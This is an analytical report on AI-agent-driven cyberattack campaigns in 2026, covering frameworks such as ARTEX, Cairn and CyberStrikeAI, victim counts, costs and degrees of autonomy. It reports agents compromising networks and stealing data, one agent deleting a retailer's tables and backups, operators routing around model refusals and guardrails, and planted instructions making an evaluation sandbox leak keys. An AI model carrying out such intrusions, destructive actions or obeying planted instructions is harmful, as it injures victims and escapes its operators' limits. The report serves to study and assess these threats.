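This reduces the work of a large campaign in a different way from adding agents at each target, because one repair can make the malware work against every target whose defences rely on the same product. Anthropic suggests that attackers could now, "at least in theory", evade detections faster than defenders can create them, but it gives no times for the rebuilds.

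The group automated much of its phishing as well. Workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent emails and monitored for successful compromises, while the operator stepped in mainly to improve the workflows' instructions. This automation, along with scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens, let the group prepare new attacks while it was still collecting data from earlier victims. Inside networks, the operator directed the agent as it ran commands and moved laterally, and a human made each targeting decision, so the campaign ran in parallel mostly before and after the break-ins.

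The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, mail from at least eight organisations, the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, which it then spent several days taking apart. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government technology authority, and compromised at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

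CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure covers organisations that appeared in the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks, so many of them may have lost nothing. But the group scanned mail and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies alone, so "more than 20" is a very low minimum if scanning counts as targeting.

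Anthropic also observes that several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a human directed every step, so more autonomy didn't reliably lead to more damage.

A smaller case from July 2026 may belong with these two. Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, describes suspected state-linked operators whose agents compromised 85 accounts in four days before the operation expanded to suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

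### One hacktivist and 42 targets

In the spring of 2026 GTG-50029, the lone French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the software providers they used. For a month the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let programs use a paid AI service, so the AI cost the hacktivist nothing. The hacktivist had built a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them, and rotated between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal use.

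The hacktivist's agent framework managed separate sub-agents for examining a target's systems before and after login, reviewing code, and checking findings from different AI models. Anthropic places this among its most autonomous cases, in which agents worked on multiple victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. Anthropic also includes GTG-50014 (the ShinyHunters affiliates) and GTG-50020, which attacked AI companies, in this group.

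With Claude's help, the hacktivist found a way to create an administrator account on certain WordPress websites, tested it on a lab copy and used it against at least four victims. Once the method existed, a script could have done much of this repetitive work. Against one target, the hacktivist instead tailored the attack, building a hidden backdoor on the spot around a newly found weakness.

The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 targets, compared with a handful of about 30 for GTG-1002. The comparison is loose because a political party's website is generally an easier target than a large technology company or a bank.

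The hacktivist stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members, payment data, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some of them from minors. A campaign-management platform lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older breaches and published search pages on the dark web, where visitors could look up by name people affiliated with the targeted movement. Anthropic found that, in its cases generally, humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and used the stolen data themselves. In this case, the hacktivist clearly chose the political enemy and decided to expose its supporters.

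### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes the shortest campaign of the period. An attacker, probably after money, broke into one organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal credentials belonging to others. The attacker's AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agent framework consisted of an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and written playbooks for scanning and harvesting. CyberInsider (2026) dates the intrusion to the second quarter and says the agents managed the scans and resolved errors as they arose.

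The six hours are more remarkable than the number of credentials because they included planning the campaign and building its tools, according to SecurityBrief Asia (2026). Klein described the framework as the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. Harvesting credentials is a much narrower task than espionage inside a defended network, so the two frameworks aren't equivalent, but an attacker can now apparently build the simpler kind in a few hours.

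The attack ran in parallel across targets, and much of it resembled an ordinary mass scan. The agents helped when something went wrong, because they fixed problems and changed the addresses they attacked from without waiting for an operator. The attacker still chose the goal, made the first break-in and assembled the framework. Google's researchers call the trend an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks, which seems fair in this case.

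In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also described an attacker who planned to use a zero-day exploit on a wide scale. Google believed AI had helped to develop the exploit. It thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit first, so there is no campaign to count.

### Online retailers and 600,000 card records

The campaign against online retailers is the best evidence from this period that agents can make different decisions at many targets at once. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (2026), Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, reconstructed the campaign from the operator's server. The operator, who wrote in Chinese, used three open-source agent frameworks. Strix searched websites for weaknesses. Cairn received a web address and an objective, such as administrator access, and worked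 for hours until it succeeded, ran out of time or someone stopped it. The operator launched and steered these jobs through Hermes, the orchestrator.

The operator took candidate targets from a service that ranks websites by traffic, and submitted 301 of them in one batch. @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* (2026) reports that the operator sometimes removed shops built on the major hosted and open-source platforms and selected those that ran their own code. Each of these shops has to be worked out separately, so a scripted attack would favour the popular platforms instead.

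Sela found that the framework chose each route in real time, after extensive probing, and that the routes mostly differed between victims. In one project, each step depended on what the previous one had turned up. The agents used a flaw in a login page to take control of the server behind it, then moved through the company's blog and its stored cloud credentials to the shop's database, where they could decrypt the card numbers.

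Between 23 and 31 August, the operator ran Strix 146 times against 138 hosts, for a total of 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours of clock time, or a little over three scans at a time on average. The campaign's volume seems to have come as much from working day and night as from running many agents at once. The campaign accelerated in September, when the operator launched 105 Cairn projects in six days.

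The human operator gave limited but steady input, typing 1,951 prompts across 260 Hermes sessions, an average of seven or eight per session. Most were a few words long. The operator told an agent to start on a target, suggested a general next step, or decided what to do once the agent was inside, including where to hide malicious code and which traces to remove.

At least 27 companies were compromised to some degree in those six days. The success rate is unknown because the operator had deleted 57 of the 105 projects before Gambit could analyse them. Sela based the count on stolen data, malicious code that Gambit found on live websites, logs, and the agents' own claims. Where Gambit couldn't verify a claim independently, it relied on the logs and on how accurate the claims it could check had been. This is reasonable, but some of the 27 may be false findings. Mediafax, drawing on Reuters,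 gives 25 companies, but Gambit's own figure is the better one to use.

Two companies together lost more than 600,000 unexpired card records, 79% of them from US issuers. The agents also planted skimmers, scripts that copy card details as customers enter them. Sela's summary mentions skimmers on five companies' websites, while @IT and Clubic's *Des agents IA volent 600 000 cartes de crédit en seulement quelques heures* (2026) report that Gambit confirmed them at 19. The lower figure may cover a shorter period. At a bicycle retailer, an agent's clean-up routine deleted 180 database tables, including the retailer's own backups.

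The "$25 a company" in Gambit's title is the average cost of a scan. It comes from the operator's review of 101 completed scans, which cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each and averaged $25.46. @IT points out that this leaves out the infrastructure and the work after entry. Gambit estimates that the whole campaign cost between $12,000 and $18,000 in AI use, which is still very little for a campaign of this size. TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* (2026) confuses the scan cost with the campaign cost by dividing the total into about $25 per target.

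None of the models in this campaign was the strongest of its time. Hermes, the orchestrator, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused the operator's requests. Strix and Cairn used cheaper models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek. Each developer could have seen only the part of the campaign that ran on its own model. Anthropic, for example, could have seen the orchestrator's instructions but not Cairn's intrusions, which ran on DeepSeek.

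### Possible overlaps between the reports

Some campaigns could appear twice, because several organisations described anonymous victims in the same months. The GTG-20006 campaign clearly does. In July 2026 Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi method that GTG-20006 used, under the name CaptiveCrunch, and Anthropic links the two. Microsoft published first and from a different vantage point, which helps in checking Anthropic's account. The breach of Mexican government systems that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October is very probably the one Gambit investigated.

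The resemblance between the FortiGate actor and Aur0ra is weak evidence of a connection. Both spoke Russian, wanted money and entered networks with working credentials, and Aur0ra appeared about two months after the FortiGate campaign ended, but many ransomware criminals fit that description. Gambit's August and September cases are easier to separate because they involved different languages, tools and ways of making money.

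Google hasn't named the actor behind the six-hour theft, at least in the coverage of its report. That coverage separately discusses TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals credentials by tampering with software packages. The ShinyHunters affiliates that Anthropic described also harvested credentials on a large scale, but that similarity isn't enough to connect any of these groups.

The most likely remaining overlap is between two reports of a card thief. In autumn 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge searched for installations of Cairn that attackers had left exposed. Besides the campaign he was mainly following, he found another attacker whose agents had helped steal a large volume of card data, according to Mediafax. This may be the attacker in Gambit's September case, which also involved Cairn and stolen card data, but neither is unique to that case. Until someone compares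 the servers or the victims, it is safer not to count Fagerland's card thief as an additional campaign.

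## What happened when attackers took up open-source agent frameworks in autumn 2026?

GTG-1002 had to build its own agent framework, but by autumn 2026 attackers could download one for free. Three such frameworks appear repeatedly in reports from that season. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are security-testing tools, while Cairn is a general problem-solving platform that the criminal in Gambit's September case had already used. Chinese developers made all three. Most of the attackers known to have used them probably spoke Chinese, although North Korean and South Korean groups also used ARTEX.

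### ARTEX and its copies

A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. It was meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets testers attack its systems to find weaknesses it can fix. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) cites an estimate by Censys, an internet-scanning company, that 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users bookmarked the project within ten weeks.

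ARTEX has no language model of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, which the operator connects to whichever model he likes. A main agent hands work to planner agents, which divide it into tasks, and worker agents, which carry the tasks out. They keep what they learn in a shared graph, a store of findings and the links between them. In the insurance broker's network, the graph might work like this:

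1. One worker finds a password on the file server and adds it to the graph, with the name of the employee who uses it.
2. A planner reads the graph, sees that the same employee has a payroll account, and creates a task to test the password there.
3. A second worker tests the password and records the result.
4. If the password failed, the planner assigns something else, and no other worker wastes time on the same attempt.

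The two workers never have to communicate directly. This makes it easier to divide tasks that depend on one another's results, which Anthropic's engineers had found difficult.

Attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI found DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable, cheap, and showed no observable guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing.

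The developer of ARTEX, Autumn-27, took it off GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. In a statement, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and wrote that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing. The developer also said it would become closed source, and *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the developer's promise that the public would get no further versions or support.

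The withdrawal had no effect on copies people had already downloaded. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families of modified copies, some with new names. Someone had published a Korean-language version the day before the withdrawal. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling access to a "Pro" version, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Microsoft does not connect the company with any attacks.

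Attackers who downloaded a copy also took a risk, because one ready-made package contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. Users downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 internet-facing installations were running in early November.

By then Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet. The FBI thinks the number of installations is higher, since many sit behind firewalls. The South Korean security firm AhnLab found signs of ARTEX at about 600 internet addresses. Some installations are legitimate, however, because testers and researchers also use the tool, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *韩国金融业接连遭黑客攻击 AI自主渗透工具浮出水面*.

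### Vapor Panda: one controller and more than 200 organisations

Vapor Panda is an espionage group that the American security firm CrowdStrike links to China and has tracked since 2021. The group began using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days after the withdrawal. Over the next 11 days it used a single ARTEX controller to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. The targets included foreign ministries in four regions, US defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers.

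CrowdStrike describes several intrusions running at once under one human operator. According to its report, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), the agents followed "multiple attack paths in parallel" through websites, cloud services, mail and remote-access systems, and changed course when a path failed. The timing fits this account, because a controller that handled 200 organisations one after another, day and night for eleven days, would have had about 80 minutes for each. The controller must have worked on several at once or given many of them only a quick scan, and it probably did both.

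The operator supplied old stolen files as well as targets. In an attack on a Greek government body, he gave the agent a file from 2022 containing authentication keys for the organisation's mail server. The organisation had probably never replaced them. The agent used the keys to pose as an administrator and read staff mail. In one user's sent messages it found settings for remote access to the internal network, which it combined with an access key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The agent worked out much of how to combine this material, but it might not have got in without the operator's files.

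Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects this case to an attack on the Greek foreign ministry, which the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has blamed on a known Chinese group. The details are similar, but CrowdStrike has not named the Greek body.

In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after entry at nine organisations, where the group had installed a backdoor. But it told CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes both confirmed compromises and organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that an intrusion succeeded.

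Nine is the safer number, though it is probably too low. In one case the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software, and CrowdStrike would have had more trouble seeing what happened on those. The claim of 140 out of 200 needs better support than a remark to a journalist, because it would be a remarkable success rate, about twice that of the French-speaking hacktivist, against targets that included foreign ministries and defence companies.

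In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Input tokens measure the text that a model reads, and agents usually reread much of the same material at every step, so the total probably counts much of the same text many times. If each request contained 100,000 tokens, the total would represent 14,000 requests. That is a lot of planning for one target, and it suggests that coordinating agents inside a network can take a great deal of computing.

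Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically ran up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The attacker probably benefits less than these figures suggest, because an agent may run ten commands to learn what an expert would learn with one. Meyers later told Korean reporters that the main danger was the speed and scale of existing methods, and that defenders could still detect such attacks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

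### Storm-0940: 2,250 attempts and an unknown number of compromises

On 21 October Microsoft described another ARTEX campaign, which it attributed to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group had attacked hundreds of organisations since at least September. Most attempts failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access to cloud systems at "many organizations" (Microsoft, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, 2026). In several cases it did so less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

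Two parts of the campaign produced the largest numbers, and some accounts have mixed them up.

The first was a burst of automated password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed attempts, peaking at 2,900 a minute. It saw no successful sign-ins, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026).

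The group did much better with stolen credentials. It had taken over the identities of several cloud applications run by ConnectWise, an American company whose software helps IT firms manage their customers' systems. It used these to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later, Huntress counted almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address, and more than 300 where sign-ins had succeeded.

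Microsoft wrote that the group tried the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts a minute, which seems to combine the two parts. At that rate the list would have taken less than a minute. The sign-ins with stolen credentials were slower, at a little over 200 in just under four minutes. The FBI later wrote that the attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, but Microsoft had said only that the group attempted to sign in to them.

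Most of this breadth probably didn't depend on agents' judgment. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list". Agents may have been more useful after entry. In some tenants, the attackers explored the customer's systems, added their own credentials and changed privileged roles. These steps depend more on each organisation's setup.

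By late November, Microsoft had seen at least six groups using ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into American telephone companies, and two groups that Microsoft links to North Korea. In one case an agent took only five minutes to get from searching public code for exposed credentials to taking data from a company's cloud store of secrets. Such a search finds the few organisations that have left a credential in public, so this case is a poor guide to the speed of an attack on a chosen target.

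### South Korean financial firms

The other well-documented ARTEX campaign was criminal and may have been one person's work. From late September to early October 2026, an attacker stole personal data from South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike found session histories, ARTEX configuration files and Claude Code memory files in directories the attacker had left open to the internet, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026).

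One server ran ARTEX with a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Claude Code, but ran some Claude Code sessions on models from Zhipu AI and xAI. A report that an attacker used Claude Code is therefore weak evidence that the attacker used an Anthropic model.

The files also contain requests for help finding places to sell Korean data and for a résumé presenting the campaign's results. CrowdStrike thinks the personal details the user supplied for the résumé probably belong to the attacker, but can't be certain.

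At least seven firms lost data on about 68,000 customers and employees, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Two banks may account for nearly all of those people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) gives figures of 25,000 for Shinhan Bank and 40,000 for Yegaram Savings Bank. The attacker got in mainly through systems for staff and business partners, including one that let brokers check the progress of loans.

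Most of the attacks on the seven firms took place over five days. That is quick, but the attacker's methods, the weaknesses exploited and the data ARTEX sent were very similar from one firm to the next, as in the earlier campaign against thirty AI companies. An official at South Korea's Financial Security Institute, who confirmed traces of ARTEX in Shinhan's logs, stressed that a hacker had carried out the attack with the tool's help, rather than the AI acting alone.

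South Korean police have since arrested seven suspects in a separate case. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the suspects attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stole about 8.2 million records.

### The government alerts

In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that various attackers had used the ARTEX framework since at least August, and that it let people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that these were the fastest cases and that the FBI gave no average.

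The FBI alert adds less independent evidence than it seems to. YAC News traced most of the alert's case details to companies. The three-hour figure came from Microsoft, so its appearance in the alert doesn't corroborate it.

The FBI also warned that ARTEX was especially effective against systems that organisations neglect, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. Its traffic is noisy and may set off alarms, but the attack can be over before anyone organises a response. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly wrote on 24 November that agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed". It expects this may change once developers design frameworks for stealth.

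Amazon published its own evidence on the day of the FBI alert. Its decoy systems had captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, agents stole keys for AI services, and the attackers used them to pay for the models that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The hacktivist GTG-50029 had paid for AI in much the same way, but the campaign Amazon recorded consisted of stealing keys.

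The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with an alert on 30 November, writing that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. This is more direct evidence than most of the FBI's, because CISA had dealt with the incidents itself, but it did not name any victims or blame any country.

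### The reported breaches of US agencies

On 4 December The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used ARTEX to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. US officials told the newspaper they had become "more confident" that the hackers were affiliated with China, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*. The CIA system was unclassified, and other spy agencies also used it to analyse publicly available information. The hackers reportedly compromised the FBI's National Crime Information Center.

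Much less of this is on the public record. The CIA declined to comment, and by the evening of 4 December none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible. A US official had earlier told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information and that the agency had resolved it. The official's account supports the claim that a breach took place, but doesn't help identify the hackers or their tools.

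Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI did not mention these breaches in its ARTEX alert or attribute them to China. CISA's statement about federal civilian agencies fits what the officials said, but it would also fit attacks on other agencies by other groups. Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not show that it attacked the government.

It is unclear what the hackers took, and the Times was unsure whether they had gone beyond opportunistic probing. It is also unclear whether one group attacked all three agencies. The case is therefore not yet evidence of parallel operation, even if the officials are right about ARTEX.

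China denied the accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, said China opposed "the dissemination of disinformation for political purposes" and the use of cybersecurity to smear it. According to the Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, the embassy also said China cracked down on hacking in accordance with the law, and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

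### Cairn: more than 1,200 websites and a very short brief

Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who searched for exposed Cairn installations, found about two dozen that criminals were using and could watch the attacks as they happened. The most active criminal was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. By mid-October the hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded with those of more than 100 companies, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*.

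The hacker's instructions to the agents outlined the preferred methods of attack in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents worked out the rest. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and discovered a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported finding a subtle flaw in the panel and using it to run commands on the server. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years.

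Successful intrusions took about 23 hours each on average, so a hundred of them would total 2,300 hours. The campaign had been going for only three weeks, or roughly 500 hours, so an average of between four and five successful intrusions must have been in progress at any one time. The agents were also working on more than a thousand sites where they failed. Reuters gives the 23-hour average for successful attacks only, but TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* applies it to every site, which would mean that more than fifty attacks were running at once.

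Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful intrusion. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports that the hacker ran more than 1,100 projects from 14 control panels, and that NorForge estimated an average of about $5 per job, including failures. Fagerland inferred the model from the name of a software component, which suggested Claude Code running on a cheap DeepSeek model. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* adds that NorForge had no usage data, and that the estimate excludes the campaign's other costs.

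Some of the compromises have independent support. Reuters reviewed the activity itself and identified victims including the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a standalone product-support site. Cummins was investigating a website run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged breaches.

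These replies show that a "compromised company" may have lost very little. Reuters couldn't establish whether the hacker had taken any data. But Fagerland believes the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems for later use, so the hacker may not yet have tried to profit from most of the break-ins.

Fagerland considers the Cairn campaign proof that agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group, discussing ARTEX, said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking with no human involved. They may disagree only about what counts as autonomous. The agents in the Cairn campaign seem to have completed individual intrusions alone, but a person set the goal, wrote the brief and started the projects.

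Cairn's author has said that the platform was not created for hacking and that such use goes against the author's intentions.

### CyberStrikeAI: a wide campaign and a deep one

Criminals had already used CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against FortiGate devices before two security firms published new cases in the autumn.

TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found a server from which an operator had used the CyberStrikeAI framework mainly against Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the framework divided the stages of an attack among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to exfiltration and report writing. It also produced fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October, at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, were "subjected to validation activity".

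Validation here means checking whether a suspected weakness is real. TrendAI did not claim that the operator had compromised all 19 organisations, so they belong in the "attempted" row of the broker table. The platform divided the work among 44 agents, but how many were active at any one moment is unknown. The best sign of a repeatable process is that the platform had produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of the evidence.

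TrendAI found two other attackers' servers at the same time and has no evidence that the three shared an operator. On one, a person led the attacks and used a model to speed up planning and programming. On the other, AI had only helped to write the tools, but the operator, an experienced attacker, had still run at least six campaigns since January with ordinary automation.

Kaspersky's case has few targets but a much better timeline. Chinese-speaking operators attacked educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. Kaspersky described one intrusion step by step:

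1. The operators broke in by hand through a database server and spent about a day on reconnaissance.
2. They did nothing more for two weeks.
3. They then installed a small program that carried out orders from CyberStrikeAI. Within two minutes, the agent had secured lasting access and examined the machine.
4. The agent spent about five hours mapping the network.
5. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database, all in less than an hour.

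The operators took three to four days to get from installing the agent to compromising the accounts that control the whole network. Kaspersky timed only about six hours of activity, so the agent was probably idle for most of that period. The operators mostly restarted their server during business hours in the time zone that includes China, which also suggests that the pace depended on their working day. They could have used the gaps to attack other institutions, but it is unclear how many they targeted at once.

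In this case, the language model ran on the attackers' server, and the program on the victim's machine contained no AI. Defenders therefore saw familiar kinds of activity, and Kaspersky concluded that agents do not yet pose fundamentally new problems for detection.

### What the agents share

The frameworks, including two earlier ones that the attackers built themselves, differ in how findings pass from one agent to another:

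| Framework | What the agents share within a target | What passes between targets |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's own | Structured notes on services, credentials and progress | Separate context for each target |
| GTG-10007's own | Results that a lead agent collects from its sub-agents | A shared memory of scan results, which supplies new targets |
| ARTEX | A graph of findings that planners and workers use | Unclear |
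| Cairn | A common board where agents post their results | Unclear; each project had its own objective |
| CyberStrikeAI | A central process that reads all results and assigns the next tasks | A common report format; no known exchange of findings |

ARTEX and Cairn connect the agents working on a target through a shared record, while CyberStrikeAI connects them through one central process. Each ARTEX planner has to read enough of the record to choose the next task, which may partly explain why Vapor Panda's planners needed 1.4 billion tokens for one network.

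Memory shared between targets is less obviously useful, because most passwords work at only one organisation. Attackers can reuse knowledge of a method, such as how to exploit a flaw in a widely used product, or a credential that several organisations accept. In the South Korean campaign the same weaknesses worked at one bank after another, and Storm-0940 used one supplier's credentials against hundreds of tenants. An operator can pass on this information in a sentence and a script can then apply it, so neither campaign needed agents that learned from one another across targets.

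GTG-10007 is the clearest exception, because its agents' results determined what they scanned next. Vapor Panda's controller may have done something similar with a single graph for all 200 organisations. If each organisation had its own graph, the campaign was closer to 200 separate jobs under one operator.

A shared record also puts the attacker at risk, since anyone who finds it can read about the whole campaign. Fagerland, TrendAI and CrowdStrike learned much of what they know from servers that attackers had left open. These records expose victims too. The Cairn panels contained passwords and access keys, and 11% of the secrets on them were still valid when a scanning program checked them.

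## Do operators with many agents attack targets directly or through a shared supplier?

Vapor Panda and the criminal who used Cairn against online shops attacked each organisation directly, while Storm-0940 used one supplier's credentials to reach hundreds of organisations. Either route can produce many victims, but agents help with different parts of the work in each.

Suppose an operator wants the client files of 200 insurance brokers. He can attack each broker's network, or he can attack the company that hosts the claims software all 200 use and copy the files from its servers. If he attacks the brokers directly, failing at one makes little difference. Attacking the software company takes only one break-in, but he gets nothing if it fails. Even if it succeeds, he gets less from each broker, because the company holds claims but not payrolls.

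If one attempt in twenty works on either route, attacking 200 brokers once each yields ten brokers' files on average. A single attempt on the supplier has the same average yield, because it has a one in twenty chance of exposing all 200 brokers' files. The supplier is therefore the better choice unless attacking it costs more than attacking 200 brokers. Agents lower the cost of the direct route. Scans averaged $25 each in Gambit's September case, and at that price scanning all 200 brokers would cost about $5,000, plus the cost of any work after entry.

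But agents can also reduce the work a supplier breach takes. They can help with the break-in and then sort through the files of 200 customers to pick out the valuable ones, a job that might take a person weeks.

### GTG-50014: several criminals and several breaches

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of criminals that it suspects are affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. The clusters had their own tools and habits, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. Anthropic's figures for GTG-50014 come from separate break-ins by different people, so they don't describe a single attacker's campaign.

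One affiliate, a French speaker who goes by frkoo, harvested credentials. Ten rented cloud servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched the code for passwords and keys that developers had left there. A second program gathered material for stealing GitHub access tokens. Verified finds went straight to a Telegram group with more than 100 categories. These two collections provided initial access for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with frkoo.

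An existing open-source program searched the apps for secrets, so the 1.8 million figure probably reflects ordinary automation and is poor evidence of agents' judgment.

Another affiliate seems to have specialised in suppliers. It broke into the software provider with roughly 200 affected customers, then copied a store of login sessions containing more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 corporate tenants in Microsoft's cloud. A token proves that a user has already signed in, so a thief with a valid one may not need the password. Anthropic says this took about 34 hours and that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work".

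Those statements may cover the whole breach or only the token theft. CyberScoop applies the 34 hours to the token theft alone. Copying a few thousand records can take seconds, so the affiliate probably did other work during that time or kept collecting tokens as more users signed in. The 2,100 token sets don't imply 2,100 break-ins, because one database may have held them all. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the token sets the affiliate used, or whether the 40 tenants were among the 200 customers.

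An attacker who breached another software company took data from thousands of its customers. Claude helped the attacker understand the company's programming interfaces, create tokens with high privileges and build tools for exporting data across customers. Anthropic describes this as speeding up the attacker's work, so the human may have been more involved than in the 200-customer case, although this breach affected far more organisations.

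Anthropic doesn't attribute the other large breaches to a particular affiliate. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the victim to pay. They got into systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

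In one of the faster intrusions, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often gave an agent only a general goal, such as making use of a credential, and left the details to it. They could therefore steal from systems they didn't understand, which helps whether they attack a target directly or through a supplier. Anthropic writes that the attackers in the supplier breaches went through customers' data "iteratively", which suggests that they took one customer after another. If so, a single fast agent might have been enough.

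### GTG-50020: one method and about thirty AI companies

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms before turning to an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, an isolated system for running automated tests. Instructions planted by the criminal caused the sandbox to expose its credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. The criminal's software switched to these keys automatically, and the attacks continued against the vendor and unrelated targets at the same time.

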